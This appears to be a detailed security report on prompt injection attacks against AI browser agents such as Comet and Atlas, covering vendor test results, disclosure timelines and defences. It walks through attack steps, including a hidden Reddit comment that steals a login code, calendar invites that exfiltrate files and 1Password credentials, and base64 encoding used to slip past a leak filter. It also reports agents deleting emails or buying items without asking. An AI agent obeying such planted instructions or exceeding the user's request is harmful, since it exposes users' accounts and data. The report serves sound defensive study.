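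OpenAI tested the model's resistance to prompt injection by giving it pages with planted instructions and counting how often it ignored them. Three of the four tests used the visual browser, which lets the model click through pages much as a person does, and OpenAI based them on scenarios its red-teamers had found. The other test used a text-based browser and synthetic examples.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
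|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempted data theft, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data that the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The percentages are the shares of cases in which the model resisted the attack; in the rest, the attack succeeded. ChatGPT agent failed in 5% of cases where a page tried to distract it with irrelevant instructions, 22% where the attack tried to steal data already in the conversation, and 33% where the agent first had to fetch the data. The Gmail exploits against Comet are of the last kind, because the emails were not in the conversation until the assistant opened the inbox. On both tests of data theft in the visual browser, ChatGPT agent did slightly worse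 than Operator with o3. OpenAI does not give the number of cases, so the difference between 67% and 75% could be partly chance.

The red-team scenarios probably make these figures look worse than a random sample of attacks would, because testers keep the attacks that work. The 99.5% on synthetic examples may be too high because those examples are easier, and someone who saw only that figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

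OpenAI also warns that these tests cover the model's behaviour alone and leave out the other safeguards. The system card lists several:

- Automated monitors and filters look for injections, and OpenAI can update them quickly when it learns of a new attack.
- The agent asks the user to confirm certain actions, such as a purchase or an email.
- Watch mode pauses the agent in sensitive contexts if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.
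- The terminal can make only restricted network requests, mainly to download images and certain datasets.
- ChatGPT's memory is off, so that an injection cannot extract data from it.

These safeguards would have stopped some of the prompt injection attacks that got past the model, but OpenAI did not publish how many. The same card does report how well the filters for biological misuse performed, so OpenAI evidently knew how to measure a filter and was willing to publish the result. One classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and a second, more careful monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a difficult test set.

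OpenAI reports that the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the relevant actions, which it considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. In eight manual tests with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, it shared nothing without confirmation. OpenAI lists all these results under the risk that the agent makes a mistake, so they show only that it usually asks when nobody is trying to deceive it. An attacker can present a harmful step as something that needs no approval, as the fake user request did with Comet. Confirmation also applies to actions that change something in the world, whereas loading a web address containing stolen data may look like ordinary browsing.

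Several cybersecurity organisations and an internal OpenAI team tested the agent by attacking it, concentrating on ways to steal data. The section on this work omits the organisations' names, the hours spent and the number of attacks that got past the prompt injection defences. OpenAI says it left out attack details to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap. That justifies withholding the wording of an attack, but not a success rate for the full product, which would not show anyone how to repeat an attack.

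OpenAI wrote that prompt injection could do more harm through ChatGPT agent than through its earlier products because the agent had access to more tools at once. Atlas then extended that access.

### How much of the card applied to Atlas

According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the July agent worked on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI. The user could take control of the remote browser to log in to a site, so the agent could be logged in only to accounts the user had signed in to for it. OpenAI advised users to consider how sensitive a site's data was before logging in, and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. In Atlas, agent mode worked in the user's current browsing session, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

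| | ChatGPT agent in July 2025 | Agent mode in Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Remote, on OpenAI's servers | The user's own |
| Logins | Sites the user had logged in to for the agent | All existing sessions, unless the user chose logged-out mode |
| Browsing history | That of the remote browser | The user's own, which OpenAI named as a source of new risk |
| Memory | Off | ChatGPT's memories off; browser memories available if the user had enabled them |
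| Watch mode, examples named | Email and banking | Financial institutions |
| Running code | In a terminal with limited network access | Not allowed in the browser |
| Evidence | OpenAI; AI Agent Index; OpenAI | OpenAI; OpenAI; OpenAI |

The model's measured resistance carries over best to Atlas, so the 67% and 78% are a reasonable first guess at how the Atlas agent would have handled similar attacks. They are only a guess because the launch post does not name the model behind agent mode. The new training that Stuckey described may well have made the Atlas agent more resistant than the July agent, but OpenAI gave no numbers to show this.

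The agent also read pages differently, at least in part. OpenAI told website owners that Atlas interpreted pages using ARIA tags, which are labels in a page's code that describe buttons and menus to screen readers. Most users never see these labels, and an attacker can write instructions in them. The card's tests of data theft used the visual browser, so their results may be weak evidence about attacks through hidden labels.

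The figures on confirmations probably also apply to Atlas for mistakes the agent makes without being attacked, because OpenAI had trained both agents to ask for confirmation and a purchase in Atlas looks much like one in a remote browser. The card contains no evidence about whether either product still asks for confirmation when it is under attack.

OpenAI's July account of watch mode is harder to apply to Atlas. It gave email and banking as examples of sensitive contexts, but the Atlas launch post mentioned only "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions". Watch mode may still have covered email. If not, Atlas lacked this safeguard for email, where Trail of Bits had stolen data from Comet users. Willison's trial on a banking site casts doubt on whether watch mode protected even financial sites.

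OpenAI had switched memory off in July to keep prompt injections from extracting it, and Atlas kept only part of this protection. Agent mode still had no access to ChatGPT's memories, but it could use browser memories, according to a later version of the help page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes filters for sensitive data, but browser memories could still contain personal details, such as where someone plans to travel. The card includes no test of whether an injected agent would reveal such details.

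However, Atlas was safer than the July agent in one respect, because it could not run code or download files. The card's restrictions on terminal traffic matter little for a browser agent without the ability to run code.

The largest gap is that the card's percentages do not measure the consequences of a failure. When the agent can access more accounts, a larger share of attacks can find something worth stealing, even if the share that fool the model stays at one third.

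OpenAI says it tested Atlas, but it appears to have published no evaluation of the browser itself at launch. The launch post gives no test results, nor do the passages that Willison quotes from Stuckey's statement, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists no system card for Atlas. OpenAI first described attacks on the Atlas agent in detail in a post of 22 December, two months after the release. Readers most needed new figures for the risks that OpenAI itself had called new, which the July system card could not provide.

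### Anthropic's attack success rates

Anthropic published its test results on 26 August 2025, the day it began a preview of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model Claude act in Google's browser. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases across 29 attack scenarios. The new safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%.

In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked the recipient to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the new safeguards, it recognised the message as a probable phishing attempt and did not delete the emails.

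The safeguards included better standing instructions for the model and a block on websites in high-risk categories, including financial services. Anthropic had also begun to test classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. By default, Claude asked the user before high-risk actions such as purchases, but Anthropic ran all its tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting in which Claude skips most of these questions. The 11.2% was therefore measured with the safeguards on but with few chances for the user to stop a high-risk action. A user who kept the default setting and read each request carefully would presumably have been safer.

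Anthropic also tested four kinds of browser-specific attack, including invisible form fields and instructions in a tab's title. Their success rate fell from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had designed safeguards for these attacks, so the result shows that it could stop attacks it knew about. Anthropic does not give the number of cases. With 20 cases, for example, a true success rate as high as 14% could plausibly produce no successes.

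The main figure, 11.2%, is also subject to chance. If each of the 123 cases were a single independent trial, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 18%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several cases share each scenario and are likely to succeed or fail together. Anthropic may also have run some cases more than once or averaged the results in some other way, since 11.2% of 123 is not a whole number. Even so, the success rate roughly halved when Anthropic changed the safeguards, which is good evidence that the safeguards helped against attacks of this type.

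Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. OpenAI tested a model without its outer safeguards, while Anthropic tested a product with most of its safeguards in place, and the attacks also differed. OpenAI's 33% rate for the theft of data that the agent must fetch is therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's 11.2%. The same problem can affect two tests by one company. Anthropic later reported a rate below 0.08% with a newer model, but the set of attacks had changed, which may explain part of the fall.

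An attack success rate is also different from the risk to a user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this distinction for OpenAI's more recent figures, which measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. The risk also depends on how often the agent meets an attack. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack and a user's agent read 1,000 pages a month, a success rate of 11.2% would give that user roughly a 1% chance of falling victim in a month. At the same rate, if 1,000 people sent their agents to a page with a planted review, about 112 of the attacks would succeed.

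Attackers can also pick the most effective attack and reuse it, whereas a developer averages over all the attacks in a test set. OpenAI describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for research based on the day's emails. An average of a few percent can easily include an attack that successful. Criminals also change their wording after a failure, which a fixed test set doesn't capture. The 11.2% may therefore be too low for a determined attacker, though it is probably too high for the average malicious page, whose author has never studied Claude.

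The rate also doesn't distinguish between harms, so a deleted newsletter and a stolen login code may each count as one success. The separate figures in OpenAI's card are more helpful in this respect to someone deciding whether to let an agent into their email, because they show that the model was weakest against data theft.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine how releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Anthropic limited the preview to 1,000 subscribers of its Max plan, asked for testers whose work was not safety-critical or sensitive, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. It acknowledged that internal tests cannot reproduce how people really browse, and said it wanted to bring the rates much closer to zero before a wider release. Willison's objection is sound for a general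 launch, but a small trial with a published failure rate is a defensible way to learn about attacks that internal tests miss. OpenAI released Atlas to the general public, and users had to estimate its failure rate from a system card for another product.

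## Attacks hidden in pages, images, emails and calendar invites

Most of what the public knows about attacks on Comet and Atlas comes from outside researchers who filmed and published proofs of concept, which are working demonstrations without real victims. One success proves that an attack is possible, but measuring how often it works requires repeated trials and a count of the failures. Brave, Guardio and Zenity produced the best-known demonstrations and published no such counts.

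### A comment on Reddit

Brave, which makes its own browser, examined Comet for comparison while developing an agent for its assistant, Leo. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes their findings, which they reported to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, 16 days after Comet's launch.

The demonstration begins with a Reddit post open in Comet. One of the comments contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user presses Comet's button for summarising the page and does nothing more. The assistant then does the following:

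1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
2. It goes to a variant of Perplexity's web address and asks to log in with that email address, so Perplexity emails the user a one-time password, a code that works for a single login.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
4. It replies to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

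The attacker reads the reply and takes over the user's Perplexity account. Step 2 uses a variant of the address because the user is already logged in at the normal one, where Perplexity would have no reason to send a code. The browser treats a different host name as a different site, so the existing login does not apply there.

A Perplexity account is worth little to an attacker compared with a bank account. But many services send login codes or password resets by email, and an assistant that can read one code in Gmail can presumably read others.

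Trail of Bits had found the same pattern in its audit three months earlier: the user asks for a summary of a page, and instructions in the page send the assistant to the user's Gmail. Brave's version is more worrying. Trail of Bits used pages that the attacker controlled, whereas Brave's instructions were on Reddit, a site that millions of people visit and where anyone can post. The stolen data also left through Reddit, as an ordinary public reply, so an attacker needs no server, and blocking employees' browsers from contacting unknown sites would not have stopped the attack. The extended same-origin policy that Trail of Bits proposed would have stopped it, because after reading the Reddit page the assistant could have sent requests only to Reddit.

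Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July, two days after it arrived, and made a first fix. Brave tested again the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. A final test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave later found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again. Chaikin and Sahib added this to their post in an undated update, which does not mention a later fix.

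Perplexity's statement to the press that it had fixed the vulnerability is therefore only partly reliable. It may have been true of the exact attack in Brave's video, since the update refers to "the kind of attack described here". But that would give users little protection, because an attacker could write a different comment.

Chaikin and Sahib propose four safeguards. The browser should keep the user's instructions separate from the page's content when it sends both to the model. It should check each action the model proposes against the user's request, and require the user's confirmation for sensitive steps such as sending an email. It should also keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that users don't enter the riskier mode by accident. Current models cannot fully enforce the separation between instructions and page content, and Chaikin and Sahib accept that a model's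 output may still be unsafe once it has read an untrusted page.

Separating the two kinds of browsing seems the most practical of the four. Summarising a Reddit thread doesn't require clicking or access to email. If Comet's summary button had called the model without giving it control of the browser, the hidden comment could at worst have produced a bad summary.

### Fake shops, phishing emails and a false CAPTCHA

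Guardio, a security firm that sells protection against online scams, published its own tests of Comet, *Scamlexity*, on the same day as Brave. Two of the three tests checked whether Comet would fall for the same frauds that people do, without any instructions planted for the AI.

In the first test, Guardio used Lovable, a tool that builds websites from a written description, to make a fake Walmart shop with a single request. A tester opened the shop in Comet and typed, "Buy me an Apple Watch." Comet found the watch, put it in the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the order without asking for confirmation. Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites that Comet and other Chromium-based browsers check, did not flag the shop.

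Results varied when Guardio repeated the test. Comet sometimes refused because it detected something suspicious, and sometimes asked the tester to complete the checkout by hand. Guardio does not report how many runs it did or how often each result occurred, so the purchase could have been the usual outcome or a rare one. The scenario also assumes that the user had already reached the fake shop through an advertisement, a spam email or a manipulated search result. Someone who had got that far might well have paid without an AI, but when Comet does the checkout, the user no longer looks at the pages where the signs of fraud appear.

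A fake shop would have had to get past both Atlas's ban on autofill data and its request for confirmation before a purchase to obtain a user's card number in the same way.

In the second test, Guardio sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo. The email linked to a phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, followed the link without checking the address, and treated the fake login page as genuine. It prompted the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form.

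Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* (2025) summarises this result as Comet giving away passwords. Guardio's description is milder, since the user still had to supply the password. The harm is that Comet makes the phishing page seem trustworthy by opening it for the user. The user then sees only a familiar login form, without the sender's address in the email, which has nothing to do with a bank.

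Guardio's third test did use hidden instructions. The user received a message that seemed to come from a doctor's office, with a link to blood test results, and asked Comet to deal with it. The link led to a page with a CAPTCHA. Comet's designers meant it to stop at a CAPTCHA and ask the user, but Guardio had added invisible text telling Comet it could solve this one itself by pressing a button. Comet pressed the button, which downloaded a file. Guardio used a harmless file. A criminal could have used malware, although a downloaded program usually does nothing until someone opens it.

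Trail of Bits had used fake CAPTCHAs in its audit, but the audit was still confidential in August, so Guardio presumably came up with the idea independently. Whatever fixes Perplexity made after the audit, the assistant still followed instructions presented as security checks.

Guardio does not mention reporting its results to Perplexity or receiving a reply. In a later study, Guardio led Comet into a phishing scam in under four minutes by exploiting the agent's tendency to reason about its own actions, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*.

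### Text in screenshots and a browser that obeyed on arrival

By October 2025, Brave had found that attackers could also exploit Comet's screenshot feature, which lets users capture a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image, in a colour people could hardly distinguish from the background. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question. The model treated the text as commands and could then use the browser's tools on the attacker's behalf.

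The two researchers suspect that Comet used text recognition, but they can't be sure because Perplexity does not publish Comet's code. Their written account is less specific than the August one about what the attack achieved, and it doesn't list any stolen items. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that instructions can reach the browser through an image, but weaker evidence of any particular loss.

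The route still matters for defence, because removing invisible text from a page's code will not catch words that exist only as pixels. Taking a screenshot also feels safer than giving an assistant full access to a page, because the user has chosen what to share and believes they can see all of it.

The same post describes an attack on Fellou, a smaller agentic browser that partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The user only had to ask the assistant to go to the attacker's website, because Fellou automatically sent the page's content to its model. In the Comet attacks, the victim had also asked for a summary or taken a screenshot. A Fellou user could have read the instructions on the page, but the model was already receiving them by the time the page appeared.

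Brave withheld details of an attack on a third browser, Opera Neon, at Opera's request and released them later. After finding weaknesses in several products, the two researchers concluded that indirect prompt injection was a systemic problem of AI browsers. The examples give some support for this, but Brave chose which browsers to test and did not report how many attacks failed.

Brave reported the screenshot attack to Perplexity on 1 October, the day before Perplexity made Comet free to everyone. One day's notice was too short to expect a fix or a postponed release, but Perplexity already knew that Brave's August attack, which was of the same kind, had needed more than one repair.

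### Atlas on launch day

Brave published the screenshot attack on 21 October, hours after OpenAI released Atlas. Brave did not mention Atlas in its post, but other people were already testing the browser and posted their results on X the same day.

A security researcher who uses the name P1njc70r opened a document in Google Docs and asked ChatGPT in Atlas to analyse it. The document contained instructions in pale grey letters that a person could barely read. ChatGPT answered "Trust No AI" instead of giving a summary. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that journalists at The Register repeated the test and got the same result.

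This shows that text in a document could override the user's request in Atlas on its first day. Nobody lost anything in the test. ChatGPT did not open another site, read an email or send data, so the test did not involve OpenAI's safeguards around actions, such as asking for confirmation before sending an email. To do real harm, an attacker would have needed an instruction that the model followed and that got past those safeguards. The attacker would also have had to get the document to the victim, which is easy to do by sharing it.

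The model might have obeyed a harmful instruction just as readily as this harmless one. In OpenAI's tests, the earlier ChatGPT agent resisted attempts to steal data less often than it resisted irrelevant instructions.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger told The Register that OpenAI's guardrails made attacks on Atlas harder, but that carefully written web content could still make Atlas respond with the attacker's text or use its tools to take actions. The Google Docs test only showed Atlas responding with the attacker's text. OpenAI later demonstrated an attack that used the agent's tools, in which the planted email made it send a letter of resignation. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that in June 2026 LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to leak credentials.

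Nolan describes another early attack on Atlas, in which an X user built a web page with buttons that secretly copied a malicious link to the clipboard. When the agent clicked one during a task, the link replaced whatever the user had last copied. If the user later pasted the link into the address bar without looking, they would arrive at a phishing site that could ask for their password and login code.

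In this attack, the model only has to click a button that seems useful, and the page's code then copies a phishing link to the clipboard. Unlike the Google Docs attack, it does not require the model to obey a planted instruction, so training a model to ignore suspicious text would not prevent it. The user still has to paste the link and believe the phishing site, and the demonstration stopped before either step.

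In its launch post, OpenAI had warned of hidden malicious instructions, so the tests of 21 October were consistent with what it had published about prompt injection. But Tangermann quotes a sentence from OpenAI's help page that sounds more reassuring: the agent "won't be logged into any of your online accounts without your specific approval". In practice, a single choice between logged-in and logged-out mode could open every account to the agent, though users could easily take the sentence to mean that Atlas would ask about each one.

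### A calendar invite that reached the user's files

The most detailed attacks on Comet came from Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. Its researchers reported the first one to Perplexity on 22 October 2025, the same day Perplexity published a post calling prompt injection an unsolved problem. Zenity (2026) announced the results on 3 March 2026 under the name PleaseFix, which covers flaws in agentic browsers from several makers.

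In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, researchers set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The attacker sent the victim a job interview invitation with an ordinary title and agenda. Far below these were instructions for Comet, which a person would have to scroll down to see. The victim asked Comet to accept the meeting.

Comet read the whole description. The instructions claimed that the normal accept button was broken and sent the assistant to the attacker's website, which Comet opened in the background while the user still saw the calendar. Part of the text imitated Comet's internal messages to itself, much like the fake system instructions in Trail of Bits' audit. An accept button on the website led to the folders on the user's computer, and the site then presented the search for a certain file as a game. Comet searched the folders, opened a file of credentials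 and loaded an address on the attacker's server with the file's contents added to the end.

The credentials were dummies the researchers had planted. A real computer might hold tax records, password lists or the keys programmers use to log in to servers.

Any browser can display local files and folders when the user types an address beginning with "file://", which is safe as long as only the user can do it. Comet's agent could also do this, and Zenity first confirmed that it would open the folders when the user asked. The attack only had to make opening them look like part of accepting a meeting. In what Zenity calls "intent collision", the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan and loses track of which steps came from whom.

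In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user, but only after it had sent the data. In the version that ran entirely in the background, no warning appeared. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a shorter post that also advertises the company's products, puts the whole attack at under a minute and argues that Comet detected the problem but could not stop in time. A warning that late does little to protect the file, so the browser has to run the check before it loads the address.

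Zenity calls the attack "zero-click", which normally suggests that the victim does nothing, but here the user had to ask Comet to handle the invitation. That is still a small requirement, since people use such assistants to manage their calendars.

Zenity's researchers tested many versions of the text on their own victim account, with different user requests, and revised it until the attack worked reliably. They do not give a success rate. Criminals could prepare in the same way, because anyone can install Comet and practise on it before sending an invitation to a real target. However, Zenity adds that so much practice gives the developer a chance to notice it.

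### The block on local files

Perplexity classified the flaw as critical and issued its first fix on 23 January 2026. Within four days, Zenity found that the agent could no longer open the address used in the attack, but could still open it if it was written another way. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that the attack no longer worked.

Perplexity fixed this with a rule in Comet's code that stops the agent from opening any local file address. Users can still open their files themselves. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, but this depends on the model recognising that an action is sensitive, while the block applies whatever the model has read. Zenity Labs praises Perplexity for treating the agent as untrusted.

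The incomplete first version shows that fixed rules can have holes too. Programmers can fix such a hole by finding the missing case, adding it and testing the result. They can't fix a weakness in the model the same way, because nobody can list all the sentences that might manipulate it.

When OpenAI launched Atlas, it said the browser's agent could not access the computer's file system. Perplexity issued its first block on such access six months after Comet went on the market. Hardly anyone needs a browser agent to look through their folders, so Perplexity could probably have left the function out from the start.

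### The 1Password vault

The block does not protect data that the agent reaches through websites. A second post in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series describes how a calendar invite led Comet into a password manager, which stores a person's passwords in an encrypted vault. In September 2025, Perplexity had announced a partnership with the password manager 1Password to make it easier for users to log in to sites while Comet worked for them.

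1Password protects an account with a master password and a Secret Key, a code that the user's device generates. Anyone who logs in on a new device needs both. But in Zenity's tests, once a user had logged in, the browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically logged the browser in to 1Password's website. An agent in that browser could then open the vault without knowing either one.

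The user again asked Comet to deal with a meeting. Following the instructions in the invitation, Comet opened the vault, searched for an entry, revealed the hidden password and sent the username and password to the researchers' server in a web address. It then returned to the calendar and told the user the task was complete.

Zenity then extended the attack to take over the entire account. Comet opened the account settings and started changing the password, and the extension filled in the current one. Comet then set a new password the attacker had chosen. It copied the email address and Secret Key from the recovery document that 1Password offers afterwards, and sent them to the attacker. The attacker now had everything needed to log in from another device, and the user's old password no longer worked.

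Both attacks required an unlocked extension. The full takeover would also have failed if the user had turned on multi-factor authentication, which requires another proof of identity at login. In companies with single sign-on, an employee could not have changed the password without an administrator's approval. Neither precaution would have protected the individual passwords in the vault.

Zenity reported the attacks to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password began investigating the next day and concluded on 24 November that its product had no vulnerability. That conclusion is defensible because the product's encryption and login worked as designed. 1Password had built them to keep out strangers, but these commands came from the user's own browser. The company still added two options and published an advisory on 30 January 2026. Users can turn off automatic login to the website, and they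 can make the extension require confirmation before it fills in a password. The confirmation prompt appears in a window that the agent cannot see.

Perplexity improved its detection of this type of attack, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from specific sites. Zenity Labs considers the last measure the strongest and says it would have prevented the entire attack. But users have to add each site themselves, and 1Password's two options were also off by default. People who have never heard of the problem are most at risk, and they are unlikely to change a setting because of it. Perplexity could have put password managers on the blocked list for everyone, but users would have lost some of the convenience it had advertised with the partnership.

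### From report to publication

Brave and Zenity both published the dates of their contacts with the developers.

| Attack | Reported | First reply | State at publication | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, Comet | 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025 | Apparently patched, but not fully | 20 August 2025 |
| Page visit, Fellou | 20 August 2025 | None listed | No fix listed | 21 October 2025 |
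| Screenshot, Comet | 1 October 2025 | None listed | No fix listed | 21 October 2025 |
| Local files, Comet | 22 October 2025 | 4 December 2025 | Fixed | 3 March 2026 |
| 1Password vault, Comet | 3 November 2025 | 1Password: 4 November 2025; Perplexity: 4 December 2025 | Safeguards added, the strongest off by default | 3 March 2026 |

Perplexity answered Brave within two days in July but took 43 days to contact Zenity about the local files. By then, Bugcrowd, which handled reports for Perplexity's bug bounty programme, had raised the flaw to its top severity level. Zenity thanks Perplexity for a quick response, which fits the weeks after 4 December better than the weeks before. The confirmed fix came 114 days after the first report, and anyone could download Comet for free throughout that time. Perplexity's security post could not reasonably have described a flaw reported the same day, but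 users remained unaware for four months that an invitation could expose their files.

Zenity had planned to publish after 90 days but extended this to 120 when it found the hole in the first patch. Brave waited 20 days before publishing the screenshot attack and lists no fix. Early publication lets users protect themselves but also gives criminals a description to work from. It is awkward for Brave, which competes with Perplexity, but Brave sent its report before publishing and left the exact wording of its instructions out of the written account.

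### Evidence of attacks on real users

In all these demonstrations, the researchers attacked accounts, computers or sessions that they had set up for the purpose. There is much less evidence of criminals doing the same to strangers. After the first attacks on Atlas, the consumer technology site Techlicious wrote that it had not seen reports of widespread attacks on real users. Isolated cases may still have occurred, and a consumer site would hear only of those that somebody had noticed and made public.

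The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI, but an entry in it does not mean that anyone was harmed. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classes a flaw that researchers had demonstrated in Atlas as an "AI Incident", on the grounds that harm was "either occurring or highly plausible".

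The closest thing to a real attack is the phishing page in Guardio's second test. Criminals had built it to deceive people, and it worked on Comet unchanged. Users of agentic browsers may lose money to ordinary fraud that nobody would record as an attack on AI. There may be so few reports of prompt injection by criminals because they have to write it for a particular kind of software, which pays off only if enough people use that software, while ordinary phishing remains cheap.

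Victims might also not know what had happened to them. In the 1Password attack, Comet reported that it had dealt with the meeting. Zenity points out that a company's logs would show the user's own browser visiting pages under the user's login, with no malware or suspicious download. Someone whose password leaked this way would more likely suspect a data breach elsewhere. The developers are better placed to find such cases because the prompts pass through their servers.

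The researchers have commercial reasons to emphasise the danger. Brave wants people to use its browser and says in both posts that it is working on a safer agent. Guardio says its detection engine easily catches the scams that fooled Comet, and Zenity offers software that monitors Comet and Atlas. These interests probably influence which products the firms attack, which results they leave out and how alarming the headlines are, but they are a poor reason to doubt that the main attacks worked. Perplexity reproduced and patched the attack on local files, and it also patched the one on Reddit. The Register repeated the one in Google Docs. Guardio's tests have no comparable confirmation, though the firm does report that Comet sometimes refused.

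Commercial interest matters more when comparing products. Guardio chose Comet because it was the only publicly available browser of its kind in August 2025, and Brave and Zenity also concentrated on it. Comet has the longer record of published attacks partly because researchers had more time with it and looked harder. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Zenity presented attacks on five AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, in August 2026.

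## Attacks through links, the address bar, memory and the browser's own code

In most of the demonstrations by Brave, Guardio and Zenity, the attacker hid text in something the user asked the assistant to read. Other researchers attacked the browsers through a link that started a conversation, an address bar that accepted requests, ChatGPT's memory, and commands that the companies' own websites could send to the browser. Some of these attacks relied on a language model's tendency to follow planted instructions, while others exploited ordinary software flaws, which a developer can find, correct and test.

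### How data crosses a browser's boundaries

The analysis of missing isolation that Trail of Bits published in January 2026 helps to separate the two. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones, areas that should not exchange data freely:

- **Chat context:** the conversation history and the agent's working state.
- **Third-party servers:** the computers that run the language model, often at another company.
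- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user deals with, each holding its own private data.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages and files.

Each of the agent's tools, such as page fetching or history search, moves data between these zones. Trail of Bits sorts the harmful transfers into four classes.

| Class | Movement of data | Example from the tests |
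|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the external network into the chat context | A planted document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| Context in | From the user's websites into the chat context | The agent read the user's name on a site where the user was logged in |
| Reverse context in | From the chat context into the user's websites or browser records | The agent added pages of the attacker's choosing to the browsing history |
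| Context out | From the chat context to the external network | The agent loaded a web address that contained the user's name |

An attacker who can only inject text into the conversation can mislead the user. If the attacker can also send data out of the conversation ("context out"), they can steal whatever it contains. If they can also pull data into it from other sites ("context in"), they can steal data from sites where the user is logged in. These three abilities are the "lethal trifecta", described by how data moves.

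In one test, Trail of Bits sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of the message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other conversations and passed them on. If the agent could operate the page, it could send them through Instagram's own chat. The extended same-origin policy that Trail of Bits proposes would stop a leak to another site, but not one through Instagram's chat, because that data never leaves Instagram. The firm had also leaked data through search terms, so it wants to bar the agent from searching the web once the conversation contains material from any site.

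Trail of Bits names no products because the affected vendors declined to coordinate publication with it. The firm's audit of Comet the year before does not show that Comet was among the browsers in this study. The study's results therefore cannot be counted against Comet or Atlas, but they can help analyze how the attacker's text got in during each named attack, how private data got out, and whether the model had to make a mistake.

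### A link that started a conversation

Perplexity lets a web address contain a question, so opening the address starts a conversation with the assistant. *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) describes how the security firm LayerX turned this feature into an attack called CometJacking. The attacker puts instructions where the question should be and gets the user to open the link. Another part of the address makes the assistant consult its memory of the user instead of searching the web. The assistant then collects personal data and sends it to the attacker's server.

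Perplexity had a check meant to stop sensitive data from leaving. LayerX got past it by having the assistant first convert the data to base64, a standard encoding that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The encoded text no longer looks like an email, but anyone can decode it.

LayerX does not make clear how much data an attack could steal. Its summary describes the theft of data the assistant had already handled, such as an email it had helped to rewrite. In its description of the tests, however, a link made the assistant copy all the messages in a connected email account. This would be much worse, because it would expose people who had never asked Comet to help with their email. LayerX does not report how often either attack worked. It also called the flaw "zero-click", according to BetaNews' *Perplexity releases AI web browser, Comet, for free; security warnings follow*,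 though the user has to click the link or visit a page that redirects to it.

The attack combines injection, context in and context out. The attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's words, whereas the Reddit comment arrived as part of a page. The security writer Bruce Schneier responded to CometJacking by repeating that language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data (Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*). He is right about the models, but CometJacking is a poor example. Even a model that could separate them perfectly would have followed the attacker's instructions, because Comet had already labelled the attacker's text as the user's request.

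A similar difficulty affects CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that Trail of Bits recommends as a long-term direction. CaMeL uses one model to plan the task from the user's request, without seeing untrusted content, and another to read untrusted content, without access to tools. Against CometJacking, the planning model would have planned from the attacker's request. CaMeL's second protection might still have worked, because its code records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks this before any tool runs. A rule against sending email contents to strangers would therefore apply no matter who made the request.

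Perplexity could use ordinary code to block attacks through links, for example by showing the question in the link and waiting for the user to submit it. The check on outgoing data is harder to fix. A programmer can add base64 to the list of things to look for, but the attacker can ask for a different encoding, and a language model can disguise text in many ways.

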